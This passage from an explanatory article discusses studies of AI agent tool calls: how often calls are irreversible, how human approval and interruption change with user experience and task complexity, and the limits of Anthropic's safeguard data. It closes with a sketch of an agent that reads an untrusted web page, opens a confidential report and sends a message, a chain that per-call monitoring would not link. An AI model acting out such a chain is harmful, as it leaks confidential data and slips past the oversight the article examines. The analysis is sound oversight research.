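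Even so, 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 calls. If an agent makes 100 calls and each independently has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible call is about 55%. But irreversible calls are probably concentrated in certain agents, such as those that send emails, so most agents would have a lower chance and a few a much higher one.

People were involved in some way in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as tasks get longer, and that experienced users may give agents more complex work.

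Data from Claude Code supports the second explanation. New users let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something went wrong. Claude Code later made auto mode its default, so these figures may no longer describe how people supervise it.

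The safeguard figures have several limitations. Claude classified the calls without seeing each customer's whole system, so it could have missed a review that happened later or credited a safeguard that didn't work. Privacy restrictions kept Anthropic from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Some of the riskiest calls were probably tests. The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls, so "80% of calls" doesn't mean 80% of agents.

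Neither study shows how many agents have a dangerous combination of access. Stein counted downloads of individual servers but couldn't see which ones developers installed together. Anthropic examined single calls from its customers and couldn't connect them into sessions. An agent that reads a stranger's web page in one call, opens a confidential report in the next and sends a message in the third would appear in Anthropic's data as three separate actions, and perhaps only the last would count as irreversible.
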